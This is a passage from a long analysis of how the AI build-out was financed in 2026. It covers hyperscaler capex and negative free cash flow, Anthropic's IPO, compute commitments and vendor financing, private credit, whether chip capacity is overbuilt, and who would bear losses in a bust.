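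| $ billion | Capex plan, January | Capex plan, October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations that remains after capex, though the companies calculate it in slightly different ways. The figures in the last column come from 王's (2026) comparison of the companies' results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

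Meta's operations produced $32.8 billion in the quarter, about 94% of the $34.9 billion it spent on capex. Nearly all of Meta's business is advertising. At Alphabet the share was about 82%. Advertisers, who ended up paying for radio and then for web search, are now also paying for a good part of AI, whether or not they use it.

Some of these numbers make the companies' finances look better or worse than they are. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the quarter because other companies delivered capacity late. Alphabet used cash to pay a $5.2 billion European fine and to stock up on AI chips that it sells to others, though it would have had a shortfall even without the fine. Amazon's shortfall is the hardest to explain away. Its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and it expects to raise capex significantly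 in 2027.

A profitable company can have negative free cash flow. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the same quarter. A data centre uses cash during construction and earns it back over years, if customers come. S&P Global Ratings expects six big builders (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative cash flow as a group in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only around 2029.

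### Who lends the rest

The four companies and Oracle have borrowed about $326 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. That is far more than the visible shortfall, probably because they are also replacing old debt and raising money early for next year's bills.

Anyone who buys an Amazon bond is lending to the whole company. If every new AI data centre stood empty, Amazon would still owe interest, which it could pay with income from its shops and the rest of its cloud business. Companies like Amazon can therefore borrow cheaply, and their bondholders do not need to know much about AI.

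Lenders to a separate company take a different risk. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt financing of roughly $36 billion by Apollo and Blackstone, two of the largest private-credit managers. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. As of June 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Anthropic gets the chips without raising the $36 billion itself, and Google's side of the deal gets paid early. The lenders have a claim on the rent and the chips, so if Anthropic stopped paying, they would be left with used chips.

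Lenders therefore want their money back while the chips still work well. At an assumed 7% interest, a $36 billion loan costs $8.8 billion a year to repay over five years and $3.4 billion a year over twenty. Lenders could finance a railway or a fibre cable over twenty years, but probably not AI chips, so Anthropic has to pay more than twice as much rent each year for the same amount of borrowing.

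Apollo and Blackstone mostly lend other people's money, much of it from insurers and pension funds, so some of the people financing Anthropic's chips are retirement savers who have never heard of the deal.

Data centres can work similarly. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases under its Anthropic Direct plan, in which partners find the land and power and run the building. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Some of Anthropic's partners depend on outside lenders, and Anthropic has warned investors that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if those lenders pull back.

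Adding these amounts to what AI labs raise or spend would count some of the same money more than once. Suppose a pension fund buys $1 billion of new shares in a lab. The lab pays the $1 billion to Amazon for computing, and Amazon spends it on servers. Investment in labs, lab spending and hyperscaler capex have each gone up by $1 billion, but Amazon has bought only $1 billion of servers.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

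Anthropic's IPO on 18 November 2026 raised $81.31 billion at $83 a share, more than any earlier IPO, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). (The title's $105 billion is in Singapore dollars.) The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic may not have received all of that money. In its October prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic planned for existing shareholders to sell some of their shares alongside the new ones. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company gets nothing from those sales.

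The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors who had bought in the offering had a paper gain of about $14 billion. Those who bought at the opening price were down 13% by the close, and their money had gone to the shareholders who sold to them.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime before going public and still had $131 billion. Investors have given or promised it enormous sums, but customers have paid for most of what it has spent so far.

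| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

The third-quarter loss followed $5 billion of extra short-term compute and about $2 billion in non-cash charitable matching. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

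### How to lose $80.7 billion without spending it

Anthropic's headline losses are much larger than the operating losses in the table. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose a supplier lends a lab $1 billion on a note that converts into 10 million shares. At $100 a share, the note is worth the $1 billion the supplier lent. If the shares rise to $500, the lab owes the supplier shares worth $5 billion and records the extra $4 billion as a loss. No cash leaves the lab, and the loss grows as investors value the lab more highly.

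The loss is partly real, because the other shareholders bear it. If the lab had waited and sold $1 billion of shares at $500, it would have issued 2 million instead of 10 million, and those shareholders would now own more of the company. But this loss comes from selling shares early at a low price, and it doesn't show whether customers pay enough to run the business.

Anthropic's operating loss in that half-year was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The remaining $7.6 billion or so of the net loss came from items outside its operations. By the end of September the net loss had reached $104 billion, including about $94 billion of accounting charges on financing agreements.

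### Bills that Anthropic can and can't escape

Anthropic's compute commitments are more serious. An amended filing on 2 November put them at $895.4 billion, as Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported. A draft from late September had listed $518 billion. The November total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

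The terms vary widely. The first three rows list the amended minimum payments from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Commitment | Amount | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | the same, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
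| SpaceX's AI business | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Arrangements not yet in force | about $213.8 billion | termination rights, or unmet conditions such as a partner's financing |

These rows don't add up to $895.4 billion, and some may overlap, so nobody outside the company can calculate exactly what share is cancellable. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers. If the last two rows are separate, roughly a third of a trillion dollars has some kind of exit.

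Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX will cost it about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and that either side can end them after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. Anthropic's right to leave is a risk for SpaceX, which already owns the chips and could lose a customer worth $37 billion a year with three months' notice.

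The payments also stretch over many years. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, also for Yicai, about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The first sum is close to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could also pay it from the cash it held before the flotation, which gives it at least a year's protection if customers disappear. Without customers, that cash would fall far short of the payments due by 2030.

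### OpenAI still depends on investors

OpenAI's customers pay a smaller share of its costs, 38% in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for that year show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. Investors had to cover most of the difference. Nearly half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

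OpenAI's finances improved somewhat in 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the company's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That implies adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion, of which customers covered 48%. At that rate, annual revenue would be $40 billion, less than the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute alone in 2026.

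OpenAI's longer-term commitments are harder to estimate. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. OpenAI closed a funding round of $122 billion in March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, and part of Amazon's share depended on later conditions. Even if all the money arrived, it would cover about eight months of these commitments at the average rate.

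But the $1.4 trillion was a headline figure for deals that OpenAI could partly renegotiate, and the spending would have started low and risen. By February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors it would spend about $600 billion through 2030. OpenAI has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't separate the minimum payments from the optional ones. The gap between the two totals is a good reason to be cautious about either.

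OpenAI has since lowered its target for a new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it seeks from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to market reports that 吕 cites. The smaller round would cover roughly two quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells access to its models and is also its customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026. That month it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more as Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the investment site inter.capital. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and the prospectus later set the minimum at $110 billion.

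The money then goes round as follows:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic for shares. The prospectus shows up to $15 billion still to come, in steps of $5 billion, as new computing capacity reaches agreed levels.
2. Anthropic pays Amazon to use that capacity.
3. Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue, which grew by 39% in the third quarter to $46 billion.
4. Investors see the growth and value both companies more highly.
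5. Amazon records a gain on its Anthropic shares. In the second quarter this came to $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's own filing.

The rise in Anthropic's value gave Anthropic a huge paper loss and Amazon a huge paper profit. Neither company received any cash from it.

A loop like this can still be ordinary supplier credit. Manufacturers have long helped good customers buy expensive machines, and a farmer who buys a tractor on the maker's credit still wants the tractor. The credit is sound if people outside the loop eventually pay for the goods. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips. If the lab's own customers then pay it $12 billion, the chips met a real demand and the supplier only brought the purchase forward. If they pay it $2 billion, the supplier has mostly bought its own chips.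 Its accounts show $10 billion of sales in both cases. The second case does the most damage when people mistake those sales for real demand, as Lucent and Nortel did.

On present numbers, Anthropic looks closer to the farmer. If Amazon invested every dollar it has offered, the $33 billion total would cover 30% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's compute costs were 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers paid enough to cover them. In the first half of 2025 those costs were about twice its revenue, so investors, including Amazon, must have paid for at least half of them. That made the loop more worrying then, although it was much smaller.

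Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, offers a purer example of vendor financing. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the company has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on equipment. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to $1.56 billion after five years. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest.

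A customer with $131 billion in the bank has reasons to rent chips other than the owner's willingness to wait for payment. But if Anthropic began to rely on these notes because it was short of cash, Broadcom's equipment would be in use, but nobody would be paying for it.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March 2026 agreement and will provide up to $20 billion more through 2030. Part of the $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can delay that part if revenue falls short. Anthropic has historically beaten the targets, and it had not drawn any of the $20 billion by the end of June. But Anthropic would need the money most when revenue is weak, so a forecaster should not count all of it as a reserve for bad times.

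### Governments have mostly stayed in the background

The US government has bought some AI but has not paid for much of the build-out. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would be well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has ended up in a legal fight with the department since getting the contract. Further up the supply chain, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid.

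Tax rules probably matter more to the hyperscalers. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over about six. On $100 of chips at the 21% federal rate, a company with enough profit keeps about $17 more in the first year and pays it back in higher taxes later. At 5% interest, the delay is worth less than $2. The tax break is close to a short, interest-free loan from taxpayers. It makes free cash flow look better while capital spending is growing and worse once the growth stops.

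Sovereign funds, which invest a state's savings, have bought shares in the labs. MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi set up for AI, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and joined its Stargate data-centre venture the following year. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, and so has GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves. These funds don't have to return money to outside investors on a schedule, so they can wait longer than most investors. They still hope for a return, and the public whose savings they manage would bear a share of Anthropic's losses.

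China's government pays more directly. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and in early 2025 a 60 billion yuan AI fund followed. City-owned funds have bought stakes in Z.ai. But the chip fund's money has to last for years, and Amazon alone plans to spend more than the fund's total in an average quarter of 2026. China's largest technology companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, pay for much of their AI work with money from their existing businesses, as American companies do.

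### Who buys the product

Businesses buy most of what Anthropic sells. About $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from companies that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). These companies use Anthropic's models for programming, accounting and other office work.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it reaches many of its buyers through three of its own suppliers. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it would lose that money if it enforced the rules well.

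Few of these customers have promised to stay. At the end of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, slightly less than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment, which would pass some of the risk to them.

From January to September 2026, customers' payments covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs. Excluding share-based pay, charitable gifts and settlement costs, the company made an operating profit of $4.1 billion. Some of its customers are start-ups that rely on venture capital, so part of this money comes indirectly from investors.

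In the third quarter, customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI about $27 billion, an eighth of the $210 billion that the four big companies spent on capex. That fraction isn't the share of AI's costs that users cover, because the new buildings and chips will be used for several years and will also run advertising systems, office software and other companies' models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from cloud customers that quarter, much of it for ordinary computing.

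The labs are among those cloud customers, and they account for much of the business the clouds expect in future. In October Microsoft reported $677 billion of contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled. In January, when the total was about $625 billion, OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of it. OpenAI will have to earn or raise most of its share before it can pay Microsoft.

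## Is AI capacity being overbuilt?

To test whether AI capacity is an overbuild, one needs the cost K, the yearly return r that investors would accept, and the number of years n that the assets will keep earning. The owner then needs a yearly payment of

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The four big builders plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. To earn a 10% return on that sum, the owners would need $195 billion a year if everything it bought lasted five years, or $78.5 billion a year if it lasted thirty, as a railway might. That is the cash they would need after paying for electricity, staff and repairs.

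A data centre contains both kinds of asset. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the facility and $0.4 billion on power infrastructure. In those proportions, the $740 billion buys $505 billion of equipment and $235 billion of buildings and power. If the buildings and power last thirty years, the yearly bill depends mostly on the equipment:

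| Equipment lasts | Equipment, $ billion a year | Buildings and power, $ billion a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 203 | 25 | 228 |
| 5 years | 133 | 25 | 158 |
| 8 years | 95 | 25 | 120 |

The $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and a lot of ordinary computing, so these totals are too high for AI alone. But they cover only one year of building. If the companies spent as much every year for five years, they would need about $790 billion a year by the end. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take in about $440 billion a year from cloud customers, before costs.

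A test that assumes equal yearly payments is also too easy to pass when equipment loses value. If rents fell by 20% a year, the $505 billion of equipment would have to earn $190 billion in its first year and $78 billion in its fifth to give the same return.

### What a chip has to earn per hour

Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has room for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, each with 72 chips, or roughly 84,000 chips in all. If the equipment lasts five years, the campus must earn $1.75 billion a year after running costs. That is $2.38 an hour for each chip if customers rent every chip all the time, or $4.75 if half the hours go unsold.

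On 28 November 2026 the B300, the chip in those racks, rented for an estimated $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If customers rented 80% of the campus at that rate, its revenue would equal its construction cost in about fifteen months, before deducting running costs.

Hardly anyone rents out a whole campus at that price, because large customers sign multi-year contracts and pay less. But half the price would still be enough. The capacity now running would be an overbuild only if rents fell by about three-quarters.

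AI capacity has exceeded demand before, though demand later caught up. In October 2024 Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless, wrote that Nvidia's H100 chips had once rented for $8 an hour and were by then on offer for less than $2.

### How long do chips stay useful?

Most AI chips will become unprofitable to run before they break, because newer ones do the same job with less electricity and space. Company accounts contain only managers' estimates of when this will happen. In 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

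Rental prices are better evidence. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate was $3.53, so a lender who values old chips at list prices will overestimate what they earn. In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for chips of that generation at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). That source is a machine-written news brief, and Nvidia benefits when buyers believe its chips hold their value.

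These rents also reflect a shortage. Suppose an old chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity costs 15 cents an hour, so the owner would rather rent the chip out for 50 cents an hour than switch it off. In a glut, old chips could keep running for years while earning back little of their cost. Where a site can't get more power, the owner may scrap them sooner to free up power for better ones. The H100's record suggests a chip can earn good money for three or four years when capacity is short, but five years is still a guess.

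### Is it bigger than the railways?

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the AI build-out was on track to dwarf the investment in America's railways (quoted in Goddard, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, 2026). The claim is based on Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. People usually compare that share with the roughly 2.2% a year invested in American railways between 1870 and 1890.

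The railway figure is an average over two decades of actual building, including quiet years, whereas the AI figure is a forecast that assumes developers will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. Columbia Business School earlier reported Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate as roughly 2.8%, so it has already risen by almost a third. If developers spend half as much as he now expects, the average will be 1.8%, below the railway figure.

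The research firm TS Lombard estimates that US spending on AI and data centres will be about 2% of GDP in 2026 alone (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). American railway spending peaked at 6% of GDP in the 1880s, according to Exante Data figures in Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure*. That peak is nearly three times the average, so the two railway estimates probably count different things. Taken at face value, they put AI spending in 2026 close to the railway average and at a third of the peak.

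The AI figures also have problems. Advisor Perspectives (2025) attributes most of the gap between official and private estimates to imported equipment. Epoch AI has to infer how much computer spending is due to AI by counting whatever exceeds the 2015–2022 trend.

Britain's manias were larger relative to its economy. Railway investment in the 1840s came to about 40% of a year's GDP, while all eight years of Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast add up to 29%. Railways also made up 71% of the value of the British stock market in 1848, according to the investment manager Payden & Rygel. The seven biggest American technology companies, which do a lot besides AI, make up about a third of the S&P 500.

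Even a perfect comparison of AI and railway spending would not show whether AI capacity is being overbuilt, because chips go out of date much faster than track. As the analyst Paul Kedrosky said of AI data centres, "we aren't building century-long infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025). About two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that owners will probably replace within ten years, so for the same share of GDP, AI investors need customers much sooner than railway investors did.

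### The case that capacity is short

Until late November 2026, most prices pointed to a shortage. Scott (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Nvidia said in November that rental prices for its B300 chip had risen by more than 60% since launch, and that its cloud customers were running at full load. The demand also showed in Nvidia's sales. Wang and Chen cite data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in the first quarter of the company's 2027 financial year.

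Orders also exceeded what cloud companies could deliver, as Microsoft's backlog showed. Payden & Rygel wrote that it worried more about the big cloud companies running out of capacity than about a surplus.

In 2001, fibre carriers had left most of their cable unused, whereas customers have rented most AI chips. But some rented chips can sit idle, because a customer pays the cloud company for a chip even when running nothing on it. Customers who fear a shortage tend to reserve more than they need, and when the fear passes they may all try to return the surplus at once.

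A little overbuilding may have begun. On 3 December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI start-ups quietly seeking others to take over their servers. Days earlier, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had reported a sudden oversupply. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

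It is too early to call this a glut. Fifty thousand chips would not fill one of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, suggests that new American curbs on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres have freed up capacity, which would be a one-off change in supply. In the week to 28 November, B300 rents fell by 5.7% while rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose. If demand were falling, rents for the older chips would probably have dropped first.

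### The case for an overbuild

There is more reason to worry about capacity that companies have promised but not finished. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, collects press reports on several of the weaker builders:

- SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has yet to complete a data centre. It needs $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI.
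- Nebius has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion that its plans require.
- Nscale depends on Microsoft and Anthropic for about 85% of its contracts. In August it had about 25,000 advanced chips running, out of nearly 500,000 planned.
- CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents them out for shorter periods, so it could lose its customers and still owe the rent.

These companies have commitments far larger than their funds, and they rely on the same few customers. If OpenAI grew more slowly than planned, SB Energy and Oracle would both lose business they are now building for.

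Delays make an overbuild less likely. By October, at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked, and the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned US pipeline was credible. The owner of an unfinished site pays interest and earns nothing from it, but the delay also keeps chips off the market and rents higher elsewhere. Cancellations may not prevent an overbuild, just as they didn't prevent one in Britain's railways in the 1840s.

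More efficient chips and software can create a surplus even if nobody builds anything. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the cost of producing a given amount of AI output had fallen by nearly 60% since May. If prices fell by as much, customers would have to use two and a half times as much AI for their spending to stay the same. So far their spending has risen, judging by Anthropic's revenue, which has kept growing quickly. For the fibre carriers, new equipment added capacity far faster than demand grew.

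Demand also has to spread beyond the first enthusiastic customers. Federal Reserve (2026) staff wrote in July that national output and employment figures showed limited signs of a broad transformation, with real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy. Programmers can still be getting excellent value from AI, but the companies' building plans depend on many more kinds of buyer.

The AI capacity running in early December 2026 does not look overbuilt, because rents were several times what a new campus needs to break even. Capacity due in 2027 and 2028 could easily be overbuilt. Each new round of building will raise the yearly bill, so revenue has to grow fast for several more years just to keep up.

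### Can statistics detect a bubble?

Economists have tried to answer a related question by studying share prices. The usual test fits an equation in which today's price equals δ times yesterday's, plus a constant, some adjustments and noise. If δ is 1, the price wanders at random. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to produce a bigger one, as it would when people buy because the price is going up. Researchers repeat the test over many periods and look for those in which δ was convincingly above 1.

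A useful technology can produce the same pattern. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble, and the standard test still detected a bubble in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the measure. They therefore predicted the Nasdaq index from productivity, patents and investment in information technology, based on how the index had moved with these from 2006 to 2019, and tested only the difference between actual and predicted prices for a bubble.

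They found no explosive growth in that difference between 2020 and 2025. Prices averaged about 17% below the prediction. With the same method, they still found a dot-com bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, but only at the weakest of the usual standards of evidence. The results for individual companies were less clear, and both Tesla and Apple showed signs of explosive growth.

The method has a serious weakness as a guide to overbuilding. Investment in information technology carries the most weight in the prediction, and each extra 1% is associated with a share price about 2% higher. If companies build too many data centres, the predicted price rises and the shares look cheaper by comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can inflate their measures and don't claim to have ruled out speculation.

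Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, corrected for a different problem. Technology shares are more volatile at some times than at others, and the standard test can mistake a volatile period for a bubble. After allowing for this, they also found no evidence of a bubble in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026. But they found signs of a bubble in six of the twelve AI-related companies they tested since 2022, and judged that episodes at Alphabet, the chip maker TSMC and the memory maker Micron were still under way. An older version of the test found signs of a bubble in eleven of the twelve.

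Their threshold gives each share roughly a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, so one mistake among twelve would be normal. The test also ignores profits, so it can't distinguish a bubble in Micron's shares from a memory chip shortage that greatly raises its profits. An episode can also end without a crash. They date the end of Nvidia's episode to September 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November, up from about $18 in January 2023.

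Both studies find more trouble in particular companies than in the market as a whole, though they disagree about Apple. Wang and Chen reached a similar view in May after reviewing the available methods. They thought bubble-like pricing was most likely among private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

### Who would lose the money?

If the assets bought with the $740 billion earn 30% less than they need to throughout their lives, the loss in today's money is 30% of the cost, or $222 billion. The four companies' shareholders would bear most of it, and they could afford to. The companies were worth a combined $10.7 trillion or so in March 2026, according to Sarkar and Wells, so the direct loss is about 2% of their value. Their bondholders would still get paid. Share prices would probably fall much further than 2%, because investors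 would also stop expecting profits from later rounds of building.

Taxpayers would share this loss even without a bailout, because companies deduct the cost of the equipment from their taxable profits and pay tax on what it earns. At the 21% federal rate, $222 billion of missing earnings would reduce federal tax revenue by up to $47 billion.

The smaller builders have much less protection. CoreWeave has $72 billion of liabilities, and in October one of its bonds fell so far that it yielded more than 15%. Parekh cites a report that bond investors saw a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and its shares partly recovered.

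Losses could also reach insurers and pension funds through private credit. Suppose a separate company owns the $8.2 billion campus, has borrowed $6.6 billion towards it, and loses its tenant to bankruptcy in the first year. If the building and power connection keep their value and the used equipment sells for 40% of its cost, selling the campus raises $4.8 billion. The owners lose their whole investment and the lenders lose more than a quarter of their money. If the tenant were Microsoft, it would keep paying rent on the empty space, and its shareholders would bear the loss instead.

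Electricity customers could have to pay for power lines built for a data center campus that closes. If a utility spent $400 million connecting the campus and recovered the money over thirty years at a 10% return, it would need about $42 million a year, or about $42 from each of a million households. Regulators know about this risk, and some now refuse to connect projects that don't bring their own power.

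People with no money in AI could still lose their jobs in a bust. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, expects that a bust would cut spending mainly by making shareholders feel poorer and by stopping construction and equipment orders. He finds the danger from fragile financing harder to judge. Wang and Chen do not expect household debt to play the central part it played in the 2008 housing crash. They recommend planning for several possible AI futures, as the International Monetary Fund does, instead of relying on one forecast.

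Governments might step in if the losses spread. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility of federal support for AI infrastructure. Within days, Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares the idea with the American railways of the nineteenth century, when the public took on much of the risk while the companies kept the rewards.

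## What would a funding contraction do to AI capabilities and to the number of developers?

Monthly AI-related borrowing fell by 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mills's *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (2026). Borrowing then recovered. Companies borrowed $80 billion in the first 29 days of November, which brought the year's total to a record $599 billion, according to *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The total at the end of September was $466 billion, which implies roughly $53 billion of borrowing in October, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same deals.

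高 reported in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* that Morgan Stanley had called September's slowdown in AI debt issuance a pause. The bank blamed heavy borrowing earlier in the year, opposition to new data centres, and a jump in interest rates that forced developers to renegotiate. Banks earn fees from arranging this debt, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but Morgan Stanley's view of total issuance proved right in October and November.

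### Cheap for Microsoft, expensive for CoreWeave

Weaker borrowers did not share in the recovery. Volta was the only company to raise AI-related junk bonds or similarly risky loans in October, borrowing $5 billion at more than 11%, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026). *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the money was for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway.

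| Borrower, October 2026 | Yearly return to lenders |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, new ten-year bond | 5.55% |
| Better-rated data-centre projects | up to 7.2% |
| Volta | over 11% |
| CoreWeave, an existing unsecured bond | over 15% |

Microsoft paid 0.65 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, down from 0.85 points on a similar bond in 2017 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*).

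Firmus, an Nvidia-backed AI cloud provider, shelved a flotation that sought a valuation above $30 billion, and SB Energy put its own on hold. Banks struggled to sell about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico. Yam News (2026) reported that the loans were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. In *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, Ma (2026) reports that OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion when it cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

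Even strong companies worried about raising money too late. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and a committee of its board thought it prudent to do so before other companies used up the available money. If enough companies raise money early for the same reason, they cause the shortage they fear.

Much of the borrowing also moved to private lenders. 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！* reported that Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX sought more than $150 billion in about a week in October, mostly for chips and partly through separate companies. Broadcom was arranging over $50 billion of this for chips it makes for OpenAI.

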